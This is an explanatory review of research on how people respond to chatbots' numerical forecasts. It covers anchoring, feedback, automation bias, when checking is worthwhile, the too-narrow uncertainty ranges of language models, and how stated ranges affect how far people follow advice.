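Even a single round figure from a chatbot could affect a home buyer's own estimate through anchoring. This is the tendency for a number people have just seen to draw their estimate towards it, even when they consider it irrelevant. Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that people start from the number and adjust only until they reach a value that seems plausible, so they stop too soon. The other is that considering a number brings to mind evidence that fits it. When the buyer wonders whether prices could really rise by 6%, she remembers the new railway station and the crowded viewings. Those memories are still fresh when she makes her own estimate, even if she has decided that chatbots know nothing about house prices.

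Zhang and Schwarz review earlier research in which a number influenced people's estimates more when researchers first asked them whether the true value was above or below it, which made the number seem relevant. The number had a smaller effect without that question, and even implausible numbers had some influence. Someone who asks a chatbot for a forecast has about the strongest reason to see the number it gives as relevant.

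A number can also push people's estimates away from it, which is the opposite of anchoring. In one of Zhang and Schwarz's studies, students guessed the shooting percentage of the basketball player ranked 108th in the league. Those with no other information guessed 42% on average, while those who knew that the fifth-ranked player made about 50% of his shots guessed about 33%. The second group probably reasoned that someone ranked so much lower must be a good deal worse.

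Anchoring is hard to tell apart from trust because both move a person's estimate toward the advice, and weight of advice measures only how far the estimate moves. Musso and Kappes's investors adjusted as much in response to an AI's recommendations as to a person's, even when they trusted AI less. They might have found the AI's recommendations sensible, or they might have been anchored by them.

Logg and colleagues' participants moved 37% of the way towards a number when it was credited to an algorithm and 21% when it was credited to people. Anchoring can't easily explain the 16-point difference, because the number was the same, but it could explain some of the 21%. The price of $29.75 kept estimates closer when it came from a retailer but not when it came from a program, which suggests that exactness works at least partly through what people believe about the source.

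Anchoring can be measured more directly with a number that people know to be worthless. In Schultze and Chen's study, students gave a weight of 0.08 to a colleague's guess when they knew it was random, and 0.44 to the estimate of a colleague as well informed as they were. If the 0.08 is anchoring, then anchoring accounts for less than a fifth of the weight they gave the informed estimate. But these students had already made their own estimates, and anchoring may well be stronger in someone who asks a chatbot before thinking of any number.

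In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) asked six language models which source they would rely on most, without asking them for an estimate. The models read workplace conversations in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In one version, a source described a plausible method but gave impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for a sample of 2,400. The models chose that source 76 to 100% of the time, compared with 7 to 36% when it gave its figure without support. Anchoring can't explain their choice because they didn't have to produce a number.

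That experiment didn't test how people react, but it matters to anyone whose chatbot searches the web, because the chatbot may favour a forecast because of the exact-looking statistics around it. Researchers could test whether such statistics also sway people who read chatbots' forecasts, and show another group the same figures described as random. If much of the effect were anchoring, lowering people's trust in chatbots would correct their estimates less than the size of the effect suggests.

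## Why users do not notice when the number is wrong

A convincing figure does less harm if the person who relied on it soon learns that the chatbot is often wrong, but people who ask about the future seldom learn this in time. Many also have no estimate of their own to compare with the chatbot's, and checking takes effort. Researchers have studied all these conditions, but nearly always with factual questions, reasoning problems or planning tasks instead of forecasts.

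### Four wrong answers in a row

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on whether people follow a chatbot less after it has misled them. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. One was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth of the same size would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

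The adviser in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after every conversation, and the 128 in the second never did. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the researchers decided at random who got feedback. They also made the adviser's task harder by having it talk each student out of the correct answer they were most confident in (95% on average). The table covers only students who held a conversation. Other students in the third experiment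 saw only a one-line hint, and far fewer of them switched.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Followed the always-right adviser | Followed the half-right adviser | Followed the always-wrong adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | Student was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Student was sure and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
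| Third | Student was sure and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, students followed the always-right adviser much more than the always-wrong one. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 48% and 38% in the last row is small enough to be chance, so it does not show that students preferred the bad adviser.

Unsure students often switch whatever the adviser argues. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance in the first experiment, but only about 3% in the third, where students were nearly certain. The fact that 48% switched in the third experiment is therefore strong evidence that a chatbot with a terrible record can still change people's minds.

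Students without feedback did notice some of the false claims. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when students disagreed with the adviser, it changed their minds 81% of the time if it argued for the true answer and 48% of the time if it argued for the false one. But those who had resisted it were no more wary on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Knowing about the errors did not always stop students from following the adviser. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, and 61% of them still followed it.

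The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using adults recruited online, all of whom got feedback. People ended up holding the chatbot's answer after 83% of conversations and the human's after 65%. The human advisers were other participants, who often didn't know the subject and had to argue for whichever answer the researchers gave them, so the result is weak evidence about human experts. The chatbot also wrote about four times as much per message. In the first conversation, it already persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, while the humans persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in a chatbot mostly starts high and falls when they see it fail, instead of building up as it succeeds.

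Feedback can also matter more than how an answer is presented. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, some with a confidence rating or sources. The ratings and sources slightly changed what people thought of the chatbot at first, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct.

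### How much of this applies to forecasts

There is reason to expect people to do better with numerical forecasts than Jones's students did, because a number can be obviously wrong, whereas a choice between two answers reveals little about the adviser. In a 2000 study that Jones and colleagues discuss, Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to date historical events and found that they could judge advisers without feedback. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 clearly doesn't know, and one who gives a range of nine centuries isn't sure. The flat buyer would likewise dismiss a chatbot that forecast a 60% rise in house prices.

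Checking whether a forecast looks plausible protects a user only against gross errors. Suppose the chatbot is usually off by five percentage points. It might give 1%, 6% or 11%, and all three would look reasonable to someone who doesn't know what will happen next year. The user can't tell from a single plausible figure how far off the chatbot usually is.

Feedback on forecasts is also much worse than the feedback in these experiments. Jones and colleagues note that real feedback may come late, may never come, or may be hard to attribute to the advice. The flat buyer will see next year's price index only after she has signed for the loan. By then, the chatbot may be a newer model and she may have forgotten the 6% forecast. If the loan proves hard to repay, the cause could be the forecast, the interest rate or a lost job. If she had asked whether she would be better off renting, she might never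 find out, because she would see the outcome of only one choice.

Even with prompt feedback, people are slow to learn whether a chatbot's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a chatbot gives each of ten unrelated events a 90% chance, but events of that kind happen only 75% of the time. There is still a 24% chance that at least nine of the ten will happen and the chatbot will look well calibrated. If the 90% is accurate, there is a 26% chance that fewer than nine will happen and the chatbot will look overconfident. Jones's students needed only four right-or-wrong results to see that an adviser was useless, but a person with one forecast a year would need decades to tell these two chatbots apart. The shop manager is in a much better position because he can compare a forecast with his sales every month.

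Other differences between the study and ordinary use could make errors either easier or harder to notice. GPT-4.5 had been instructed to argue for errors, while an ordinary chatbot's errors are usually accidental and may be easier to spot. Nobody paid the students for accuracy, and five short conversations are very different from years of use. A long-time user has seen plenty of feedback, but most of it concerns recipes, emails and computer problems, and that experience may lead them to overrate the chatbot's house-price forecast.

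### Giving up on "I don't know"

For many questions about the future, "I don't know" is the correct answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still give that answer when an AI offers another one. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline any question. Some participants could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model. The researchers chose these questions because the model got them wrong almost every time.

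The AI reduced "don't know" answers most in the second experiment, from 44% of questions to 3%. In the third experiment, people with no money at stake rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100 on average without the AI and 76 with it. Across the last three experiments, people with no money at stake got 27.5% of answers right without the AI and 9.2% with it. Since people with the AI attempted more questions and still got fewer right, some of them must have abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out. In the final experiment, the AI's answer appeared on screen without anyone asking for it, and "don't know" answers among people with no money at stake still fell from 35% to 1%.

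The fall in accuracy does not show how much harm chatbots do, because the researchers selected questions that the model would get wrong. The three stronger models they tried all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

Whether the fall in "don't know" answers was unreasonable is more debatable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone used to chatbots getting film trivia right had reason to expect a correct answer, and in the unpaid groups there was no penalty for a wrong one. The experiments do show that people will adopt an answer, and feel much surer, with no evidence that the adviser knows the subject. The researchers say that nobody has yet tested whether "don't know" answers fall as much when the AI is usually right.

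Paying for accuracy helped a little. In the last three experiments, half the participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. When participants could choose whether to ask the AI, those with money at stake asked less often (on 4.93 of six questions versus 5.44 in one experiment, and 4.53 versus 5.27 in the next). They also overruled it more often.

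| Experiment | Right answers with AI, unpaid | Right answers with AI, paid | "Don't know" with AI, unpaid | "Don't know" with AI, paid | "Don't know" without AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 10% | 17% | 1% | 2% | 21% |
| Fourth | 11% | 16% | 2% | 8% | 41% |
| Fifth | 7% | 14% | 1% | 7% | 39% |

Under that payment rule, people should decline whenever they think they are less than 50% likely to be right. In the third experiment, paid people without the AI got 33% of answers right, declined 21% and got the rest wrong, which works out at a loss of about 8 cents over the six questions. Those with the AI would have lost about 38 cents. Larger stakes might have made people more careful, but the researchers did not test them.

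A house buyer who admits she has no idea what prices will do can keep a bigger reserve. If she replaces "I don't know" with a chatbot's forecast of 6%, she may drop the reserve. Judge-advisor experiments don't measure this change, because every participant starts with an estimate.

### Doubting oneself and believing the AI

People who turn to a chatbot for help are a self-selected group. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party. Before each one, participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's, and could then ask to see a plan written by GPT-4. Those who asked tended to have less confidence in themselves and more in the AI.

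A second study, with 300 people, assigned the advice at random to test its effect. Seeing the advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. Someone who asks for a forecast because she feels unsure may therefore come away more confident in the chatbot and in her own grasp of the subject, without having learned whether the figure is reliable.

The researchers had also removed an important step from each of the AI's plans. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check it thoroughly and missed key information. Students in Skitka's flight simulator made similar errors of omission when they missed events that the automated aid had not announced. The task here was planning a dinner party rather than forecasting, but a forecast can also leave out something important, and a reader who doubts her own knowledge will have trouble noticing.

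Jones and colleagues similarly found that the less confident people were in their first answer, the more easily the adviser swayed them. People who described themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, but those who scored high on enjoying effortful thinking were modestly harder.

Users who are right to doubt their own judgment have a good reason to take advice, but feeling ignorant about house prices is not evidence that the chatbot's forecast is accurate.

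### The effort of checking

Automation bias is another possible explanation. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review traced this bias to how people divide their attention, with people most likely to skip independent checks when their mental load is heavy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives another possible cause, that people consider the system's judgement better than their own. If effort is the main cause, people should accept more errors when correcting them takes more work, but if belief in the system matters more, people's attitudes to AI should predict who accepts errors.

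Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested both with 2,784 people. Participants compared a figure for a company's greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, with its source table. The researchers had written the figures themselves and deliberately included errors. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the others also had to type in the right one.

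The extra work made people correct fewer of the AI's figures and let more errors through, as the effort explanation predicts. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis.

Among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors and were less accurate. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no reliable difference, and neither did the AI's early record. People who first saw three wrong figures treated the next seven much as people who first saw three right ones did, which fits what Jones found when there was no feedback.

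People caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits, which they could spot by looking at the table, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. So they missed some errors through lack of knowledge rather than laziness. In the interviews and surveys behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of chatbot users said they always checked what they were told, 51% said they checked selectively and 11% said they never did. The researchers thought lack of expertise explained most of the failures to check.

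In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions using a chatbot that was right on three of them, while a browser extension recorded which other pages they visited. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and little on the answer itself. Some checked everything because they wrongly thought the questions were too hard for a chatbot, and others checked nothing. Neither habit helps people tell a good forecast from a bad one.

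People can also overestimate how much time a chatbot saves them. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, gave people simple tasks such as naming ten Olympic medallists. People expected the AI to save them more than a minute per task on average. It saved no time overall, though those who used it reported less mental effort. Someone who thinks a chatbot has saved her a lot of time may be reluctant to spend that time checking its answer.

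However, haste doesn't explain much. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes experiments by Shaw and Nave on "cognitive surrender", which means accepting an AI's answer uncritically instead of reasoning for oneself. Participants solved puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer, and could ask a chatbot that was sometimes made to give wrong answers. Among 485 people who worked either with a 30-second limit or without one, those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it.

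Pay and feedback together had a larger effect. In another experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave some of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and immediately told them whether they were right. These people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest, and followed its right answers slightly more often. They had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback, but other results suggest that feedback mattered more, since a bonus alone did not help Beck's participants and modest payments alone helped Marcoccia's only a little.

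A person deciding on a large loan has more reason to take care than anyone in these experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts working on tasks that suited their jobs, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. The reviewers suspect that much of the bias in such studies comes from participants who had no reason to check properly. The flat buyer has a reason to check, but has less to check against than Beck's participants, who had the true figure in front of them.

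### When deferring is sensible

Marcoccia and colleagues say that following AI advice is usually rational, and there is a good case for this because people's own judgement is often poor. In Jones's experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so a student who gave up a "certain" answer on the adviser's advice was not being foolish. People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task, both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

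Checking everything would waste time too. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) includes a simple rule for when to check. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, V what a right answer is worth, D the damage a wrong one does and c the cost of checking. Trusting the answer is worth pV − (1 − p)D on average. Checking it first is worth pV − c, because the person pays for the check but acts only on right answers. Checking is therefore better than trusting when

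p < 1 − c/D

and better than ignoring the answer when p is above c/V.

If a chatbot's forecast of a museum queue is wrong, a visitor might waste £5 worth of time, while checking it might take £1 worth. Trusting it unchecked is reasonable if it is at least 80% likely to be right. If a bad house-price forecast could cost a buyer £5,000 and she values an evening spent checking at £50, she should trust it unchecked only if it is at least 99% likely to be good enough to act on.

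The rule assumes that a check will show whether the number is right, which isn't possible for a forecast. The buyer can look up past price rises and other forecasts, but not next year's index. If her research would catch only half the bad forecasts, the threshold drops from 99% to 98%, so the check is still worth the evening. But the rule depends on p, the chatbot's reliability on questions like hers, and without feedback she can only guess p.

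The case for deferring to the chatbot also covers only its estimate. A newcomer to the city with no view on prices may do best to adopt the chatbot's 6%, but she should be no surer of it than the chatbot's record justifies. In Marcoccia's third experiment, unpaid people with the AI averaged 76 out of 100 for confidence while getting 10% of the answers right.

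## Whether a range helps: how often it holds the truth and how people respond

Adding a range to a chatbot's forecast is weak protection against over-trust. Language models' ranges contain the truth much less often than they should, and most experiments find that people follow a figure slightly more when it comes with a range. Suppose the chatbot had told the flat buyer to expect a rise of 6%, with a 95% chance of a rise between 4% and 8%. The range should show her how large the chatbot's usual errors are and give her a reason for caution, but it may be too narrow, and she may rely on the 6% slightly more because of it.

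### Coverage and width

Coverage is how often stated ranges contain the true value. If a chatbot gives 95% ranges for 100 quantities, about 95 of those ranges should contain the true value. If only 60 do, the ranges are too narrow.

Coverage alone is a poor measure of quality, since anyone can reach 100% by giving wide enough ranges. Researchers also use the Winkler interval score, which adds a penalty to the width of the range when the truth falls outside it, so lower scores are better. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the truth and the nearest end of the range, and for a 95% range it is 40 times. If prices rise by 2%, a 90% range of 4% to 8% scores 4 + 20 × 2 = 44, while a range of −1% to 13% scores only its width, 14. If prices rise by 6%, the narrow range scores 4 and the wide one 14. With these multipliers, forecasters get the best average score by giving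 the range they actually believe.

### Ranges that stop widening

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, measured how often models' ranges held the true answer. They used FermiEval, a set of questions that call for rough estimates of real or imaginary quantities, not forecasts. One asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten, here about ten trillion, and the models gave each range as two powers of ten. The researchers asked for ranges at four confidence levels, from 90% to 99.8%.

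The 99% ranges contained the right answer only 65% of the time on average. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Stated chance that the range holds the answer | Coverage of the ranges the model wrote | Coverage of ranges built from its internal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The share of the model's written ranges that contained the true value hardly changed as the stated chance rose. Its 99% ranges were about as reliable as its 90% ranges.

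Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel" to explain the plateau. They suppose that a model has, in effect, a full spread of plausible answers but treats one slice of it as the whole each time it replies. If the slice holds 65% of the spread, a request for a 90% range produces the middle 90% of the slice, which covers 0.9 × 65%, or 58.5%, of the full spread. A 99% range covers 64%, a 99.8% range covers 64.9%, and coverage can't exceed 65% at any level.

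The theory also suggests a remedy. If the slice moves at random from one reply to the next, a user could ask for a 90% range many times, then take the 5th percentile of the lower limits and the 95th percentile of the upper limits. Epstein and colleagues prove that this recovers the right limits of the full spread as the number of replies grows, if the theory is true. But they present the theory as an assumption, and GPT-4o-mini's figures also fit a simpler one, that the model writes much the same range whatever percentage the user asks for.

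For the last column of the table, Epstein and colleagues instead used the probability the model assigned to each possible power of ten. They built each range by adding the most likely powers until their combined probability passed the stated level. These ranges came much closer to their stated levels, so, as in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the model's internal probabilities were a better guide than its written answers.

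### Larger models, more reasoning and web search

The FermiEval models were small and are now old. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including some of the strongest of late 2025, on 400 questions about existing statistics, such as the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers calculated the answers from raw survey, health and job-market data, so that the models were unlikely to have read them. Each model gave a best estimate and a 95% range.

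The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Nine of the models could reason with more or less effort before answering. With more effort they wrote wider ranges, but neither coverage nor accuracy reliably improved across the nine. Some apparent differences came from which questions the models answered. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model used up its allowance on 89% of the questions before writing an answer, and the questions it did answer tended to be easier.

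Web search made the estimates worse overall. In a small trial with four models and 25 questions from each dataset, search increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical error by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four at the low effort setting used, seemed to improve, but that could have been chance. A search for unpublished statistics can find only related ones, which may have made good estimates less accurate. The buyer's question is different because recent news and published price records bear directly on it.

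### Ranges for real forecasts

The best evidence on forecasts comes from *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tested eleven models on 1,000 questions written from news articles, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and the models could search about 320,000 articles from before that period. The models had to give 90% ranges, which should contain the true answer 90% of the time. Ranges from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro contained it most often, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 did worst, at 61.5%.

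Chatbots' ranges for real forecasts are too narrow, though much less so than their ranges for obscure statistics. Claude Opus 4.5's 95% ranges contained the true value for 42.6% of the obscure statistics, while its 90% ranges contained it for 65% to 73% of the forecasts when Qin and Andriushchenko supplied some background. Coverage on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to coverage on another.

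Some of the forecasting questions were also easier than they might seem. One asked how many deaths officials would have confirmed by October 2025 from an Air India crash in June, and by August news reports gave most of the answer. Coverage may well be lower than the averages on questions that were still wide open, such as next year's house prices. Coverage was about 86% when models searched once before answering and about 65% when they searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko think the models searched more on harder questions, so the difference doesn't show that searching lowered coverage.

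More reasoning mostly helped on these questions. Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort, with 78%. That differs from what Hobor and colleagues found, perhaps because the forecasting questions came with background that a model could reason about. Letting models search also helped, mainly with the weaker models.

Coverage also depends on how people ask. When Qin and Andriushchenko left the 90% out of the request, so that the models had to choose how wide a range to give, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Few people who ask a chatbot about next year's prices think to name a percentage. GPT-5.1's forecast of Montreal's population in 2027 included an unrequested "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million, with no percentage. Nobody can check whether ranges like that hold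 the truth as often as they should, because there is no stated rate to compare them with.

How often a range contains the true answer also depends on the size of the number. Most models' ranges contained it more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, as a percentage rise in house prices usually would be, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000.

A range that is too narrow can still be informative if the chatbot gives wider ranges when it is more likely to be wrong. All eleven models did this to some extent, though some much more than others. Results were less encouraging in an older test, *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), which asked six models to estimate 178 little-known statistics on health, pay and company finance, and to express each estimate as a spread of probabilities. The models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, and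 their estimates were about as informative as a sample of five cases from the data, such as the weights of five patients.

Ranges from newer models can still miss the truth more often than they should. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested AI agents on invented datasets, with questions such as how much irrigation increases soil erosion. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew the answers. On the standard version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, but its 95% ranges covered the true value only 46% of the time. Across twelve models, most of the serious numerical failures were ranges that missed the true value even though the best estimate was within 25% of it. These tasks were data analysis, not forecasting, so the 46% does not carry over to house-price forecasts.

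### How much wider the ranges should be

If a chatbot's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre and 44% lie within 0.58. A "95%" range that contains the true value 44% of the time therefore extends 0.58 standard deviations to each side instead of 1.96, so it needs to be about 3.4 times as wide (1.96 / 0.58).

Widening the buyer's range of 4% to 8% by that factor extends it from 2 points either side of 6% to about 6.7 points, or roughly −1% to 13%. Her own estimate of 2% is outside the original range but well inside the wider one.

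| Test | Stated chance | Coverage | Times wider the ranges should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, best of eleven models | 90% | 79.1% | 1.3 |
| Forecasts, worst of eleven models | 90% | 61.5% | 1.9 |
| Existing statistics, best result | 95% | 44% | 3.4 |
| Existing statistics, worst result | 95% | 9% | 17 |
| Data analysis, GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 46% | 3.2 |

The last column is a rough guide. It assumes that each range is centred on the best estimate, that the estimates are not consistently too high or too low, and that extreme misses are rare. A chatbot that is usually close but occasionally far off would need even wider ranges. If the ranges from the buyer's chatbot contain the true value as often as those from the models in the forecasting test, making them 1.3 to 1.9 times as wide would be enough, which is about 2% to 10% at the widest.

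### Correcting a range with past misses

Conformal prediction corrects ranges without assuming a bell curve. If the shop manager wants ranges that hold his monthly coat sales 90% of the time, the method uses the forecaster's past misses to work out how wide they need to be.

1. He collects 19 past months in which the chatbot gave a best guess and a 90% range, and looks up what he sold.
2. For each month, he divides the chatbot's miss by the width of its range. If it forecast 100 coats, with a range of 95 to 105, and he sold 112, the result is 12 / 10 = 1.2.
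3. He sorts the 19 results from smallest to largest and picks the 18th. (The rule is to multiply one more than the number of cases by 0.9 and round up.) Say it is 1.5.
4. For next month the chatbot forecasts 160 coats, with a range of 150 to 170, which is 20 wide. He goes 1.5 × 20 = 30 coats to each side of 160 and gets a range of 130 to 190.

The method works because, if next month is like the past 19, its result is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places when he sorts all of them together. Sales will fall outside the new range only if the result lands in one of the top two places. The chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%, regardless of why the chatbot's ranges were too narrow.

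Hobor and colleagues used this method, finding the multiplier from 30% of each model's answers and applying it to the other 70%. This brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort and subject. The multipliers were typically between 2 and 5. Hobor and colleagues describe this as making the ranges two to five times as wide, but in their formula each half of the new range is the multiplier times the full width of the original, so the new ranges are four to ten times as wide.

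Epstein and colleagues used a version that adds the same amount to both ends of every range. It gave all their models nearly perfect coverage on new questions. It also cut the average interval score by about a quarter at the 90% level and by more than half at the 99% level, so the better coverage outweighed the extra width.

The guarantee, though, holds only on average over questions like the past ones, so the corrected ranges may still be too narrow for hard questions and too wide for easy ones. If the manager moves his shop or a rival opens next door, the past 19 months are no longer a reliable guide to how wide the range should be. A 95% range also needs at least 19 past cases, and the flat buyer has none. With 19 to 38 cases, the rule uses the largest result, so one blunder sets the width of every later range.

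Conformal correction also doesn't change the best guess. A corrected range of −1% to 13% would reflect the uncertainty better than 4% to 8%, but the buyer would mainly learn from it that the chatbot doesn't know what prices will do.

### What people do with a range

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) found that people did not think less of advisers for giving a range, even though a range admits that the figure could be wrong. In its 11 studies, 4,806 people forecast uncertain events after receiving advice, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They also did not mark advisers down for giving a numerical probability or saying that one result was more likely than another, but they did think less of advisers who said they were "not sure". When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick the adviser who gave uncertain advice than the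 one who gave certain advice. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that people disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably".

Those studies measured how people judged advice, which can differ from how far they follow it. Gaertig and Simmons measured how far people follow advice in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, which covers 12 studies with 17,615 people. Everyone made a forecast, then saw an adviser's best guess, and at least half also saw a range around it. A typical message predicted that two football teams would score 45 points in total, with a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. The best guess was the same with and without the range, and people earned money for accuracy. The advice came from statistical models in ten studies and supposedly from human advisers in the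 other two. None of the studies used advice from a chatbot.

In 11 of the 12 studies, people who saw a range followed the advice more, and in seven of those the difference was statistically significant. In the other study, the difference was one percentage point. The table gives some of the results, most of which are the percentage of times people chose the adviser's forecast over their own. Two are weights of advice.

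| What people forecast | Without a range | With a range | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball scores, one choice for all games | 10.4% | 17.5% | Yes |
| Baseball hits, the one exception | 50.6% | 49.6% | No |
| Baseball hits, random advice | 31.1% | 35.4% | Yes |
| Football points | 30.4% | 33.1% | Yes |
| Football points, weight of advice | 0.30 | 0.32 | No |
| US deaths from Covid-19 by a set date, weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.52 | Yes |
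| Other people's survey answers, 95% range | 34.8% | 40.8% | Yes |

The effects were small, averaging about three percentage points for the sports forecasts, and in most of these studies they were helpful. Participants kept their own forecast about two thirds of the time even though the model's was better, so moving them toward the model's forecast reduced under-trust.

When the advice was bad, the same effect increased over-trust. In the study with random advice, participants saw predictions of the number of hits in baseball games. The predictions were said to come from a human adviser, but the researchers had picked them at random. More participants adopted the random number when it came with a range of nine hits either side. In another study, which compared good and random advice directly, the range had about the same small effect on both.

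### Two reasons a range persuades

Gaertig and Simmons offer two explanations, the first of which is that a range makes an adviser more credible. People know that a football score is uncertain, so an adviser who admits it may seem better informed than one who gives a single number. In the study of survey answers, people rated the accuracy of the adviser's predictions at 5.37 out of 9 without a range, 5.67 with a 75% range and 5.77 with a 95% range, although the predictions were identical. Allowing for these ratings reduced the effect of the range on people's choices by nearly two thirds. In the other studies, a range clearly increased people's confidence in the adviser less than half the time. Those studies asked about confidence only after people had decided whether to follow the advice, so the decision could have affected their answers.

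The second explanation is that a range lets people see when their estimate is far from the adviser's. Someone who forecast 70 points might see 45 as just a different opinion, but from a range of 30 to 60 she can see that the adviser considers 70 unlikely. If this is right, a range should have most effect on people whose estimate falls outside it, and the data mostly fit. In the Covid-19 study, a range raised the weight of advice from 0.49 to 0.56 among people whose first estimate was outside it, and lowered it from 0.43 to 0.37 among those inside. The two groups differed in other ways, and the researchers made the comparison after seeing the main results, but eight of the eleven studies they could split this way showed a clear effect on people outside the range.

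This second explanation matters a great deal for chatbots, because narrower ranges exclude more people's estimates. The flat buyer's 2% is outside a range of 4% to 8%, which implies that she is probably wrong. A range of −1% to 13% would include her estimate and might make her more willing to keep it. A chatbot range that is too narrow would therefore push her harder towards a less trustworthy figure.

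### Do people notice when a range is too narrow?

People would be less exposed to this danger if they were suspicious of narrow ranges, but they seem to pay little attention to width. In the study of survey answers, people followed the adviser equally often whether it gave 95% ranges or the narrower 75% ranges.

The ranges in that study also contained the true answer less often than their stated confidence levels implied. For each question, the researchers randomly set the adviser's best guess to the true answer, 5 above or below it, or 11 above or below it. The 75% ranges extended 5 or 6 to each side of the guess and the 95% ranges extended 7 to 10, so both contained the true answer unless the guess was off by 11, which gave them coverage of about 60%. The "95%" ranges were about as overconfident as GPT-4o-mini's in FermiEval, but they still raised the share of people who chose the adviser's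 forecast from 34.8% to 40.8%.

Following this adviser was probably still wise, because the adviser's guesses were off by 6.4 on average and most participants' own estimates differed from them by more than that. So the study doesn't show that narrow ranges cause over-trust, but it does show that a range can persuade people even when it is less reliable than stated.

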